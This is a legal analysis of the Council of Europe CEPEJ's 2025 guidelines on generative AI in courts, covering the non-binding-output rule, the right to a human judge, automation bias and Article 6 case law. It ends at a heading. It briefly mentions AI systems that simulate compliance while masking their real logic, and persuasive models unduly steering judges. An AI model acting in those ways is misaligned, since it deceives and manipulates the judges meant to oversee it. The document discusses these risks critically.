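# The rule that generative AI output never binds a judge, and the right to a human judge, in European court guidance

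## Courts, judges and generative AI in Europe

Courts in a number of European countries now use generative AI, software that produces new text or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data. Judges and court staff use it to summarise case files, edit prose and look for earlier judgments, and some newer systems propose drafts of judicial documents. In December 2025 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), which issues guidance to courts, limited this use. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), generative AI output never binds a judge, and anyone whose case goes to court keeps access to a human judge. The rule leaves open whether older human rights law already contained it, and how much it protects a litigant whose judge may disregard the AI output but always follows it.

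### Two organisations, and three kinds of legal text

CEPEJ is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. The Council has 46 member states, according to its *Securing the Digital Future* page, and all of them have ratified the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. A person who has lost in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the state violated this right. CEPEJ itself does not decide cases. Its working group on AI has six full members, who are judges and justice officials from six countries, and EU institutions attend only as observers. CEPEJ links the group's work to Article 6 on its *Cyberjustice and AI* page.

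The European Union is a separate organisation of 27 states, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe. It passes legislation, including the AI Act of 2024, and its Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on the interpretation of EU law. The United Kingdom and Norway belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, so CEPEJ addresses judges in London and Oslo as well as those in Rome and Madrid, while the AI Act is EU law. The EU can also join a Council of Europe treaty without being a member of that organisation, and it ratified one on AI on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

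A treaty binds the states that have ratified it, once enough of them have done so. The European Convention on Human Rights has long been in force. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the EU ratified in May, is not yet in force, although the Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page showed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, which counts towards the five but not the three.

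The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every EU state without the need for a national law. It classifies AI that helps a judicial authority to research facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts, as high-risk. Such a system is lawful only if it meets strict requirements, including human oversight. The main requirements will apply from December 2027, according to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026).

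CEPEJ's guidelines are soft law, official guidance that courts and states ought to follow but that nobody can enforce. Their rule that AI output never binds a judge is therefore not legally binding. A litigant who wants to insist on it in court has to find the same content in a treaty, a statute or a national constitution.

### What a judge does, and where the software comes in

In an ordinary dispute, a roofer might sue a homeowner for an unpaid bill, and the homeowner might answer that the roof leaks. Deciding the case involves several tasks for the judge, and generative AI can be used in each of them.

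| Step | In the roofer's case | Where generative AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | What did the two agree, and does the roof leak? | Summarising the file, transcribing the hearing, extracting names, dates and amounts, marking what the parties dispute |
| Weighing the evidence | Is the homeowner's expert more convincing than the roofer's photographs? | Setting each side's arguments against the other's; giving an opinion on who is more credible |
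| Interpreting the law | What counts as a "defect" under the statute? | Finding and condensing earlier judgments |
| Applying the law | Is this leak a defect, and how much comes off the bill? | Comparing the case with similar claims; proposing an outcome |
| Giving reasons | Why did one side win? | Drafting all or part of the text |

CEPEJ considers most of the uses in the right-hand column suitable, at least with judicial checks and after a gradual introduction, but not the opinion on credibility. Any chatbot will supply such an opinion on request, but CEPEJ wants the assessment of evidence, like legal reasoning, to remain the judge's task.

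The steps in the table are less separate than they look. Suppose an AI summary of the file leaves out a letter in which the roofer admits to having used the wrong tiles. A judge who reads only the summary will weigh the evidence without the letter, apply the law to the wrong facts and write careful reasons for a bad judgment. The line between "preparing" a decision and "making" it is therefore harder to maintain than it sounds, because a tool used at the first step can determine the outcome even if it never proposes one.

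Discussions of AI in court often raise two weaknesses, and one is the invented citation. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and references to judgments have a very regular form (a court, a date, a case number), so the model can produce one that looks perfect but refers to nothing. Invented content of this kind is called "hallucination". Judges in Berlin reprimanded the bar after fabricated case numbers and judgments turned up in appeal papers, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. In its guidelines, CEPEJ regards such errors as inevitable, or at best open to mitigation, with current technology, and as more likely in general commercial products that have no link to a verified legal database. But a program can check whether a cited case exists, and CEPEJ recommends automatic citation checks. Invented citations are therefore a reason to keep AI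 output non-binding only as long as the systems still produce them.

The other weakness is automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The German federal government named it among the risks of AI-supported decisions in its answer to a parliamentary question, heise online reports. CEPEJ describes a version specific to judges, the "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by the system's apparent speed and accuracy stops opening the original judgments and the documents in the file. Better technology may not solve this. If accuracy creates the trust, users could be less prepared for an error from a system that errs once in a thousand cases than from one that errs once in ten.

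### Two senses of "binding"

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output, matters for the rule because an output can be binding in practice without being binding in law. An output is binding in law if a legal rule obliges the judge to follow it. Higher courts' rulings on points of law often bind lower courts in this way, so a judge who disregards one makes a legal error that the losing party can appeal. An output is binding in practice if judges nearly always follow it although no law requires them to. Non-binding output is any AI suggestion, summary or draft that the judge has no legal duty to follow, however often judges follow it in practice.

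Reading the law is enough to determine whether an AI output legally binds a judge, but determining whether it does so in practice requires data. The share of AI drafts that judges accept can mislead. Suppose judges sign 98 out of 100 drafts unchanged and rewrite two. If only those two were bad, the judges did what careful judges should do. If ten were bad, at least eight bad drafts became judgments. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so a useful measure would have to show which drafts were wrong and what the judges did with them.

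AI advice can influence judges even when they have no legal duty to follow it. A court administration might ask judges to explain each departure from the software's proposal, which makes agreeing easier. A fluent, confidently worded draft may also persuade them. CEPEJ treats pressure, persuasion and automation bias as dangers to judicial independence in their own right, alongside any formal duty to follow the machine. Earlier that year, CEPEJ's *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), written by its AI advisory board, had made the related point that tools that predict outcomes from past decisions may indirectly push judges to conform to a statistical model. Measuring how strong these influences are in practice requires experiments.

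### What courts actually use

In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its European Cyberjustice Network, through which member states exchange experience with court technology. It approached 43 states and 33 answered. 46% of respondents confirmed that courts use generative AI. Of that group, 74% named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or DeepL, and 52% named tools tailored to the courts, so at least a quarter named both. They most often mentioned summarising documents and other editorial help, and none reported using generative AI to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

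These percentages are approximate. Fifteen states out of 33 would round to 45%, and no whole number of states out of fifteen gives 74% or 52%, so CEPEJ may have counted more than one answer from some states. The survey is also poorly suited to detecting what CEPEJ calls "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of public commercial tools inside the judiciary, because a judge who pastes a case file into a private chatbot account has little reason to tell the ministry.

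CEPEJ keeps a public inventory of court technology, and states contribute most of the entries. By June 2026 CEPEJ had listed 176 tools, 51 of which it added in 2025. It classed 33 of the new ones as decision support and 25 as information and assistance services, with many tools in two categories. Only two were classed as predicting litigation outcomes.

"Decision support" tools are usually less involved in the verdict than the name suggests. The category covers software that summarises texts or extracts specific details from applications, as well as calculators for sentences and compensation, so not all 33 tools advise judges on who should win. Not every tool in the inventory is AI, either. At the end of 2024, when the inventory had 125 entries, CEPEJ remarked that states tend to label almost any new court software as artificial intelligence. The 2025 entries, however, focus heavily on generative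 AI and language processing, which CEPEJ regards as a significant shift from the general digitalisation of earlier years.

CEPEJ so far knows of no decision-making process in the courts that runs without any human supervision, though this reflects an absence of reports rather than the result of an audit. The best-known supposed exception is an Estonian "robot judge" described in a 2019 article in *Wired*. CEPEJ pointed out that the article relied on unverified data, and Estonia's justice ministry has denied that it is developing a robot judge.

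Much less is known about how the tools affect the quality of justice. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but CEPEJ has seen no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and states have no systematic way of collecting data on its effects. This is the most serious gap in assessing whether AI output binds judges in practice, because an inventory can show that a drafting tool exists without showing what judges do with the drafts.

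The developers of a Bulgarian system in CEPEJ's inventory trained a model on anonymised court decisions that judges had selected from various fields of law. The model looks for recurring patterns and generates drafts of judicial acts, using mandatory case law and further decisions chosen by appellate and cassation judges. CEPEJ classifies the system as outcome prediction, although drafting is a large part of its purpose, and also expects it to detect inconsistent case law. CEPEJ does not say whether the system is in regular use.

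When generative AI drafts a decision from rulings selected by appellate judges, the judge must follow any mandatory case law the draft repeats, but the draft itself adds no duty. Where the selected rulings are not mandatory, a first-instance judge may well still take the draft as a sign of what will survive on appeal. That gives the judge a practical reason to sign it, regardless of whether it is right.

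StruKI, short for "structuring with AI", is a German project to build an assistant that organises and summarises the contents of court files. The justice ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a state in the south-west, described it in a state parliament paper, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025). The ministry commissioned two parallel feasibility studies, each with a prototype. The IT company Materna worked with judges of the social court in Ulm, and the software firm Codefy with judges of the regional court in Karlsruhe. Federal funds of €9 million cover StruKI and some smaller AI applications. The ministry hoped for a first, limited version in early 2026, but that February it still described the assistant as under development, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Digitalisierung in der baden-württembergischen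 Justiz* (2026).

When asked in 2025, the ministry said it was not pursuing systems that propose decisions with reasons. It cited the principle that the final decision belongs to a human, and the practical reason that judges spend considerably more time working out the facts and the points in dispute from the file than reaching the decision. Structuring is therefore the sensible place to save labour. If StruKI works, it will take over part of the reading on which everything later in the case depends, and a judge can check its account of a long file only by going back to the file.

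Lower Saxony's MAKI project, which is in development, is meant to help courts with mass proceedings, which involve large numbers of similar claims. In its answer to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the Baden-Württemberg ministry said it expected MAKI to be able to propose concrete decisions based on the earlier rulings of the same panel of judges. The ministry said it was following the project but left open whether its own courts would adopt it.

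## The CEPEJ guidelines of December 2025

CEPEJ adopted the guidelines at its plenary meeting in Strasbourg on 4 and 5 December 2025. Its working group on cyberjustice and AI had prepared them, with the Spanish judge Javier Ercilla García as expert. The first part gives operational advice on choosing and introducing generative AI software. The second part sets out legal principles, grouped by article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its paragraphs 55 to 63, under Article 6, contain the rule on non-binding output and the human judge. These paragraphs matter most for software that proposes concrete decisions, as Lower Saxony's MAKI may one day do.

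### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

CEPEJ writes in paragraph 55 that only judges hold judicial power under constitutional and statutory law, so courts should not delegate decision-making, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. Courts may use the software for auxiliary or preparatory work. CEPEJ does not define "preparatory", and the word covers even a summary that omits a decisive letter.

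Judges therefore remain solely responsible for every decision, whatever technology they used (paragraph 56). They should fully understand the system's limitations and thoroughly review all AI output before putting it into a judicial act or decision. Taken literally, this duty of review covers only text that ends up in the judgment, not a summary that the judge reads but never copies. CEPEJ partly fills this gap in paragraph 20, where it asks judges to verify that AI summaries of judgments, procedural documents and appeals match the originals.

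Paragraph 57 deals with direct and indirect pressure on judges. A court president who circulated figures on how often each judge departs from the software's suggestions would be applying indirect pressure. CEPEJ wants judicial independence to include freedom from "technological coercion", and it gives judges a right to opt out of receiving AI suggestions. A judge who opts out never sees the suggestion, which protects her better than a right to disregard it after reading it.

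The core of the rule is in paragraph 58. AI output "shall never be binding on judges", courts may not make its use mandatory, and judges do not have to specifically justify departing from what the system proposed. This is the only one of the nine paragraphs in which CEPEJ uses "shall". In the others it mostly uses "should".

The ban on compulsory justification keeps courts from making it easier for judges to agree with the software than to disagree. In paragraph 60, CEPEJ extends the ban to any mechanism that pressures judges to justify themselves. That would cover a comment box that opens whenever a judge deletes the sum proposed by the software.

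Under paragraph 59, developers should not prioritise persuasiveness when designing these models, because a persuasive system could exert undue psychological influence on judges and encourage automation bias. CEPEJ cites a randomised trial of how well language models persuade people in conversation. The paragraph is weaker than it looks because it covers only developers' aims. A model trained simply to write clear, confident legal prose may be just as persuasive.

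Under paragraph 61, courts should document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and the parties have a right to know which elements of a decision it assisted with. CEPEJ does not specify what form disclosure should take. A line at the end of the judgment might be enough, or the court might have to tell the parties earlier, while they can still object.

Paragraphs 62 and 63 contain the right to a human judge. CEPEJ derives it from the right of access to a court, which it sees at risk where automated systems replace human decisions or make them harder to reach. This section does not examine whether the Strasbourg case law on Article 6 supports that derivation. The safeguards should guarantee "meaningful access to a human judge", confine generative AI to assistance and prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions. The prohibition is fairly clear, but it is unclear what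 makes access "meaningful". If a human judge signs two hundred drafts in an afternoon, a litigant in one of those cases could still doubt that anyone had judged it. CEPEJ sets no minimum, such as a duty to read the file.

### A phased rollout

In paragraph 35, CEPEJ proposes that courts introduce generative AI gradually rather than begin with drafts of judgments. In a preparatory phase, courts audit their readiness, train staff and create oversight committees. In the first phase after that, the software handles tasks that do not directly affect decisions, such as extracting names and amounts from documents, transcribing hearings after they end or answering simple procedural questions from the public. In the second phase, it may produce hearing minutes, draft routine orders, link the parties' arguments to one another and check whether an appeal meets the formal requirements. At this stage,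 courts should run A/B tests, which compare two ways of working, and look for bias in decisions.

The guidelines allow AI drafts that incorporate the relevant case law only at the end of the third phase, and only in highly standardised procedures with well-established precedents. To reach that point, a court needs a positive evaluation of the earlier phases, specific approval for each further step and a plan for going back. A human must still analyse and approve every output in the last step.

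The evaluation requirement has a weakness. In the first two phases the software drafts routine orders at most, so good results there are little guide to how judges will treat a draft that proposes who should win. For the system as a whole, CEPEJ suggests measuring user satisfaction, feedback from judges, lawyers and citizens, performance compared with the old system, and reductions in the length of proceedings. None of these indicators counts bad drafts, so a court could do well on all of them while its judges were signing such drafts.

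Paragraph 36 confines all of this to pilot projects in simple cases: payment orders, claims for fixed sums, small oral trials, standardised fines and labour claims over uncontroversial amounts. All the evidence should be documentary, which removes much of the danger because the judge has no oral testimony to weigh.

Paragraph 37 requires full human judicial intervention in cases that affect fundamental rights, involve minors or incapacitated people, or may end in detention, and it limits generative AI to technical support in those cases. CEPEJ must mean "fundamental rights" fairly narrowly here. A protocol to the Convention protects property, so on a broad reading even a debt claim would need full human intervention, and the list of pilots would be empty.

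Paragraph 66 is hard to reconcile with this boundary. In it, CEPEJ asks for human-readable explanations of AI recommendations that affect liberty, but recommending whether to detain somebody is more than technical support. The paragraph may be a fallback for states that use such systems anyway, though CEPEJ does not present it as one.

### A claim for €2,400

Suppose a translation agency sues a small publisher over three unpaid invoices totalling €2,400. The file contains the contract, the invoices and some emails, and there are no witnesses, so the case fits the list of pilots. The court's system drafts a judgment granting the claim in full. The judge then reads the emails, finds one in which the agency agreed to take €500 off the third invoice because it had delivered late, and awards €1,900.

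| Question | Answer in this case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What could she have refused? | The draft itself, before seeing it | Paragraph 57 |
| What must she review? | Every passage of the draft that she keeps, including the sums, the dates and each cited judgment | Paragraph 56 |
| What must she give reasons for? | Why the publisher owes €1,900, and why the email releases it from the other €500 | The ordinary duty to give reasons |
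| What must the court disclose? | That generative AI assisted with, say, the account of the facts and the passage on the first two invoices | Paragraph 61 |
| What need she not explain? | Why her figure differs from the draft's | Paragraph 58 |

The third and fifth rows are easy to confuse. The judge must give the agency a reason for the missing €500, as she would if the software did not exist. Her reasons concern the email and the contract. She does not have to explain why she departed from the draft, because the draft is not evidence.

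She found the email by reading the file. Checking the draft would not have led her to it, because every invoice and judgment in the draft could be genuine and correctly quoted even though the email was missing. If she had reviewed only the passages she meant to keep, the result would have been a judgment for €2,400. The duty in paragraph 56 protects the publisher only if "thoroughly" includes looking for what the draft omits.

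Paragraph 58 removes the formal burden of justifying a departure, but disagreeing still takes the judge more work than agreeing. To award €2,400 she would check the text and sign it, whereas for €1,900 she also has to write a new passage on the email.

The agency might also want to see the draft that would have given it the full sum. Paragraph 61 lets it learn which elements of the judgment AI helped with, but not see a copy of a rejected draft. In paragraph 51, however, CEPEJ lists equal access for all parties to AI-generated outputs among the safeguards of a fair trial. If that means both sides get the draft, the agency's lawyer will build an appeal on it, and the departure from the draft will need defending after all. Paragraph 58 better supports a narrower reading, under which neither side may see AI output that the court withholds from the other.

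### From "under user control" to "never binding"

The rule developed over seven years. In December 2018, well before ChatGPT, CEPEJ adopted its European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems. The last of the Charter's five principles is "under user control", which the Council of Europe summarised as ruling out "a prescriptive approach" and keeping users informed and in control of their choices. CEPEJ (2018) explained in a presentation note that judges should be able to go back at any time to the decisions and data behind a result, and should remain free to depart from that result in view of the particular case.

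Paragraph 58 builds on that freedom, but the 2018 position was looser. CEPEJ also wanted users to be told in clear language whether the solutions an AI tool proposed were binding. It thus allowed for binding AI solutions and asked only that they be labelled honestly. The Charter addressed private legal-technology companies as well as courts, so the "users" included people other than judges. For judges, the 2025 rule excludes binding output from generative AI altogether.

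In its Opinion No. 26, the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE, 2023), an advisory body of the Council of Europe, insisted that judges alone must make decisions, "explicitly and implicitly". It described how a tool might come to decide implicitly, without any formal power to do so. Judges who let software find and assess the evidence may gradually lose the skill of doing it themselves and come to depend on the software. Its support may then become "the de facto decision". If the tool also reports how judges generally decide, each judge who follows the trend strengthens it. In effect, control over decisions passes to the people who design the tools.

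Two years before the guidelines, the CCJE was thus describing output that is binding in practice. This was a prediction about judges, and the CCJE offered no measurements to support it. It did not oppose AI assessments of a case's merits as such. It thought they might help judges evaluate their conclusions, which suggests that a judge would reach a view before consulting the AI. The CCJE also warned that AI could weaken the judiciary's control over which judge gets which case. CEPEJ nevertheless put assistance with case allocation in the first, supposedly harmless phase of its rollout.

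A few days after the CCJE's opinion, CEPEJ turned the Charter into a questionnaire for those who buy or build court software. CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), the revised version, has 29 questions and lists 14 risks. One risk is the "forced use of AI", which arises from how a system fits into the judicial process and from a missing or hard-to-reach opt-out. The right to opt out in paragraph 57 addresses this risk. Another risk is that AI replaces access to the judge. CEPEJ sees this risk, to some extent, even in decision-support tools if judges are encouraged not to question the result.

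Two months later, CEPEJ's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) by judicial professionals* (2024) advised individual judges and other justice professionals to stay in control of the decision, check every answer and always indicate when generative AI had produced an analysis or content. The advice on disclosure became paragraph 61, which makes disclosure a right of the parties rather than a courtesy from the judge.

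The 2024 note was stricter about drafting than the guidelines. In the note, CEPEJ told professionals to reformulate AI text before putting it into legal documents. It also advised against using generative AI where the user must know how an answer was reached, or must produce "a genuinely self-derived answer". Both conditions arguably apply to a judgment. In the December 2025 guidelines, CEPEJ accepted AI drafts of decisions in standardised cases, subject to thorough review, and no longer asked judges to reword them.

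The last step before the guidelines came in January 2025, when CEPEJ's AI advisory board published notes it had written for a consultation with France's Cour de cassation. The notes, CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), separate help with writing from help with deciding and propose an order of work for drafts. The judge first settles the essential points of the decision and enters them in a template. The system then writes the draft using standardised prompts, and does not respond if the judge has skipped the first step. Finally, somebody checks that the draft matches the judge's points.

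Under this procedure, the judge in the payment claim would have read the emails, entered "€1,900" and the reason for the deduction, and then received a draft for that amount. She would not have had to resist a machine proposal for €2,400. CEPEJ did not carry the procedure over into the guidelines, which allow the software to propose a draft before the judge has formed a view. This weakens the guidelines, because having the judge decide the result first protects against undue influence more directly than anything in paragraphs 57 to 60. The procedure would also save less time than starting from a software proposal, which may be why it was dropped, though CEPEJ gives no explanation.

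CEPEJ's board was more permissive on full automation. It wrote that, because litigants can appeal, the question could arise of automating first-instance decisions in standardised matters where the facts are usually clear and the stakes are low and purely financial. Two paragraphs later, it called for a guaranteed right not to face a fully automated decision. These positions are compatible only if litigants can refuse an automated decision, or perhaps if an appeal to a human is enough. Paragraph 63 of the guidelines then ruled out total automation of judicial decisions, with no exception for small sums.

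Payment orders remain a borderline case. CCJE members reported that some states use automated proceedings for low-value civil claims. If a court computer issues an order to pay and the debtor can cancel it simply by objecting, the order could be seen as either a judicial decision or a formal demand that nobody has contested. Whether such procedures comply with paragraph 63 depends on the meaning of "judicial decision", which CEPEJ does not define.

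### Which reasons would survive better models

CEPEJ gives two kinds of reasons for leaving decisions to humans. Some depend on the present limits of AI, while others are reasons of principle that would hold however good the technology became.

Paragraphs 24 and 25 base their advice on the current limits of generative AI. CEPEJ argues that it should not replace the judge's assessment of evidence because it cannot develop causal logic. Courts should not entrust it with cases that need a novel interpretation of the law, because it has no "intrinsic understanding" of truth and falsehood. They should also avoid it for recent legislation whose interpretation is still developing, since a model not specifically trained on the new rules may adapt poorly. This last reason no longer applies once a developer has done that training. The claims about logic and understanding come from academic work of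 2024 and 2025 and may also become outdated, since what AI can do changes quickly.

CEPEJ gives both kinds of reason in paragraph 26, which concerns constitutional review, in which a court checks a law against the constitution, and the similar check against international treaties. CEPEJ says these reviews involve value judgments beyond the current capabilities of AI. It adds that even if this changed, humans would still have to do the task, since it affects how citizens have decided to govern themselves.

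If a model interpreted new statutes better than experienced judges on a test the judges considered fair, paragraph 25 would give no reason to keep it away from such cases. Keeping it away might still be right, but would have to be justified on other grounds. The second argument in paragraph 26 would still apply, because it does not depend on performance. A model would not gain the authority to interpret a country's constitution through skill alone, just as a brilliant foreign lawyer would not.

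One could object to the argument from self-government that giving constitutional review to a machine could itself be an act of self-government. In most European countries, citizens do not elect their judges. They govern themselves through a constitution that determines who the judges are, and they could in theory amend it to give constitutional review to a machine. CEPEJ's best answer is probably its remark that the spirit of each period influences constitutional review. If interpretation keeps adapting the constitution to changing values, a people that hands interpretation to a machine also gives up many later decisions. This seems plausible, but it is an argument about how much a people may sensibly give up, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

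A bigger difficulty is that paragraph 26 does not cover most of what courts do. The agency's €2,400 has no obvious connection with how citizens govern themselves. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because in several European countries any judge may have to check a statute against the Convention, even in a dispute over an invoice, though most such disputes don't raise the question. The rule in paragraphs 58 and 63 covers every case, so for ordinary claims it needs a justification other than paragraph 26.

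The rule itself provides some of that support. Under paragraph 55, judicial power belongs to judges by law, however well a machine performs. But this only establishes who has the power, and a legislature that wanted to change the law would ask why judges should keep it. Independence, the concern of paragraph 57, is a more fundamental reason. Pressure on a judge to follow the software is wrong even when the software is right, because the parties are entitled to the judge's own view. This explains why output must not bind a human judge, but not why the judge must be human.

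The CCJE came closer to an explanation. It argued that many judicial decisions involve discretion and depend on the facts of one case, and that judges also develop the law, correcting or adding to it where it falls short. Technology that discouraged their critical thinking could stop that development. The CCJE did not distinguish between two possible versions of this argument. One is about ability, and would fail if a model exercised discretion well and proposed sensible new rules. The other is about authority, because whoever fills a gap in the law makes a choice that others must live with, and they may want to hold a person to account for it. This second version would hold however capable models became.

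The legal article *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* finds the European approach coherent and well suited to current technology, but expects more advanced systems to test the assumptions behind it. This will probably happen first in cases like the agency's, where the facts are on paper and the sums are small. In those cases, arguments based on the technology's present limits will weaken soonest, and CEPEJ's own arguments of principle apply least.

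### Two paragraphs that do not fit the rest

In paragraph 43, CEPEJ asks that the system activate without any action by the judge and that procedural law determine its use in advance, for certainty and consistency. Under paragraphs 57 and 58, however, use is never mandatory and a judge may decline to receive suggestions. If the law provides in advance that the system runs in every payment claim, it is unclear what a judge could still decline.

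The most charitable reading is that legislation would set out where the tool is available, and the judge would decide whether to use it. For example, a procedural code might provide that the system prepares a draft in every claim under €5,000 unless the judge declines. The CCJE had similarly recommended that technology assisting judicial decisions have a legislative basis, and that judges, not administrators, exercise any discretion over its use in particular proceedings. Litigants would also benefit, because they would not have to wonder why the judge used the tool in their case but not in another.

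This reading loses some of the consistency that paragraph 43 was supposed to bring, because two agencies with identical claims get different procedures if some judges decline. An opt-out also does little if the draft is already on the screen when the judge opens the file, so the system would have to offer the choice first or store a standing refusal. Otherwise the arrangement comes close to the "forced use" that CEPEJ lists as a risk. Where paragraphs 43 and 58 still conflict, paragraph 58 should prevail because it has the stronger wording and is based on Article 6, whereas paragraph 43 is part of the advice on awareness and training.

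In paragraph 74, CEPEJ wants AI systems in the judicial sphere to disclose their internal inference process, and adds that courts should employ "only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes". Read strictly, this excludes today's language models. Such a model computes each word from billions of numerical values, and nobody can determine from them the complete reason why it wrote one sentence and not another. If asked, the model can only generate more text as an explanation, which may not match the computation. CEPEJ recognises this danger and warns against systems that only simulate compliance while masking "their real logic".

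A rule this strict would defeat the purpose of the rest of the document, in which CEPEJ recommends specialised language models for courts and describes in detail how to introduce them. The advisory board had pointed to expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down, as one type of system that could comply. CEPEJ noted in January 2025 that they produce results a person can follow. But expert systems are not generative AI, and a guideline on generative AI makes little sense if it permits only other kinds of system.

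On a more generous reading, "process" means the steps of the whole system, excluding the inner workings of the model. Other passages support this. In the same paragraph, CEPEJ asks that systems be able to name the specific source of each statement they generate, and in paragraph 51 it explains traceability as detailed logs of inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions. Current technology can come much closer to providing this. The assessment questionnaire also supports this reading. In it, CEPEJ asks for measures to explain the model and its criteria if they are not clear and understandable, whereas for some other failings it tells the court to reconsider the deployment.

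In the agency's case, the draft would then have to link each statement to a page of the file. The judge could quickly check that the third invoice was for the stated amount. But the links wouldn't show her why the draft ignored the email, because a missing statement has no source to link to. The generous reading makes paragraph 74 workable, but it requires ignoring the words "only" and "internal". CEPEJ intends to review the guidelines periodically, and this sentence would be a good one to rewrite first.

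### What force the guidelines have

Oberto (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*, discussed the 2018 Charter as soft law and the Framework Convention on AI as hard law. He wrote as president of another CEPEJ working group, on judicial time management. The 2025 guidelines are also soft law, so a court does not break the law simply by ignoring paragraph 58. In their first paragraph, CEPEJ describes their aim as "practical advice" for judicial professionals and the authorities that run the courts.

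Soft law can nevertheless acquire legal force indirectly. A ministry that buys a drafting system can demand in the contract that judges be able to switch it off. CEPEJ suggests that courts have suppliers complete the assessment questionnaire as part of a tender, so that courts can hold them to their answers. A legislature or judicial council can also copy the rule into national law or its own instructions. This route matters for Spain, among others. How much either route helps a judge or litigant depends on who can enforce the contract or the copied rule. If the supplier leaves out the off switch, the ministry can sue for breach of contract, but the judge who wanted to use it probably cannot.

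The guidelines can also support a legal argument. Suppose the court president did order the judge to justify choosing €1,900 instead of the draft's €2,400. She could cite paragraph 58 as evidence of what European justice officials consider necessary for judicial independence. A judge reviewing the order might find that persuasive, but only national law or Article 6 could oblige that judge to set it aside.

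## Whether Article 6 already requires a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, unlike the CEPEJ guidelines, legally binds the states. It gives anyone involved in a dispute over civil rights and obligations, or facing a criminal charge, the right to an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The article does not contain the word "human", which the drafters had no reason to add in 1950.

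A litigant could try to derive two rights from this text. One is to have a human being decide the case, and the other is to have that person decide without being unduly steered by software or by the people who installed it. If a court used a computer to order the publisher to pay the €2,400, with no judge involved, the publisher would invoke the right to a human decision. If a judge had signed the computer-generated draft without opening the emails, the publisher would have had a human judge and could complain only about how she reached the result.

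### No ruling so far

The Strasbourg court has apparently not ruled on either right in a case about AI in judging. Judge Saadet Yüksel said at a January 2025 seminar that the Court had not yet heard a case directly related to AI and human rights, though she thought one likely (her speech is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Court also lists the cases it selects for its guides to Article 6. The 50 newest entries in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Civil* list run to 29 October 2026, and those in its *Article 6 Criminal* list to 3 November 2026. None concerns AI in judging. The lists are selective and could omit an obscure decision, but the Court is very unlikely to leave out its first ruling on a machine judge.

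The closest cases concern technology used for tasks other than judging. In Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland, decided in 2019, prosecutors had used a search program to sift a huge amount of data from a collapsed bank. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, recounts that the Court accepted the sifting but considered that the defence should have a chance to help set the criteria. The Court found no violation on that point. Selecting evidence for the prosecution is very different from giving judgment, so the argument for a human judge has to start from what the Court has said about tribunals made up of people.

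### What counts as a tribunal

The Court gave its standard definition of a tribunal in 1988, in Belilos v. Switzerland. A tribunal decides matters within its competence on the basis of rules of law, after proceedings conducted in a prescribed manner. It must also be independent and impartial, and its members' terms of office and its procedure must offer sufficient guarantees. In Belilos, a "police board" consisting of one municipal official from police headquarters had fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration in Lausanne. The Court found that the official did not meet this standard because he could return to other police duties, and an ordinary citizen would see him as loyal to his colleagues.

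Most of this definition concerns what a body does. Software that took submissions from both sides and applied the statute to them would arguably perform the function of a tribunal. The reference to "members" presupposes people, but the Court was describing the tribunals it knew, not deciding whether a machine could be one.

The Court said more about the qualities of judges in Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland, decided in December 2020 by its Grand Chamber, the 17-judge formation for the most important cases. When Iceland was setting up a new court of appeal, the justice minister replaced four of the fifteen candidates an expert committee had ranked highest with four others. One of these four later sat on the appeal of a man convicted of driving offences. The Grand Chamber held that the man had not had a tribunal established by law. It reasoned that the very notion of a tribunal implies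 judges selected on merit, who have both technical competence and moral integrity.

Developers can test a machine's competence. Moral integrity is harder to assess because it could mean two things. If it means reliably honest conduct, a system that cannot take bribes might have more of it than some judges. If it means that somebody could have done wrong, chose not to and would have had to answer for it, today's software cannot have it, however accurate it is. The Grand Chamber did not need to choose between these meanings because the case concerned a minister who had interfered with appointments. Its reference to moral integrity is probably the strongest support for a human judge in the case law on tribunals, but it is a weak basis for excluding machines because it was written to protect appointments from politics.

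The Court could also develop the meaning of "tribunal" over time, because it treats the Convention as a living instrument to be read in the light of present-day conditions. In Demir and Baykara v. Turkey (2008), the Grand Chamber accepted that non-binding European texts can help show how states understand a Convention right. CEPEJ's paragraphs on access to a human judge could influence how the Court reads Article 6 in this way, as evidence of agreement among the states. That evidence would lose weight if several states began to let machines decide small claims.

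### Independence, impartiality, hearing and reasons

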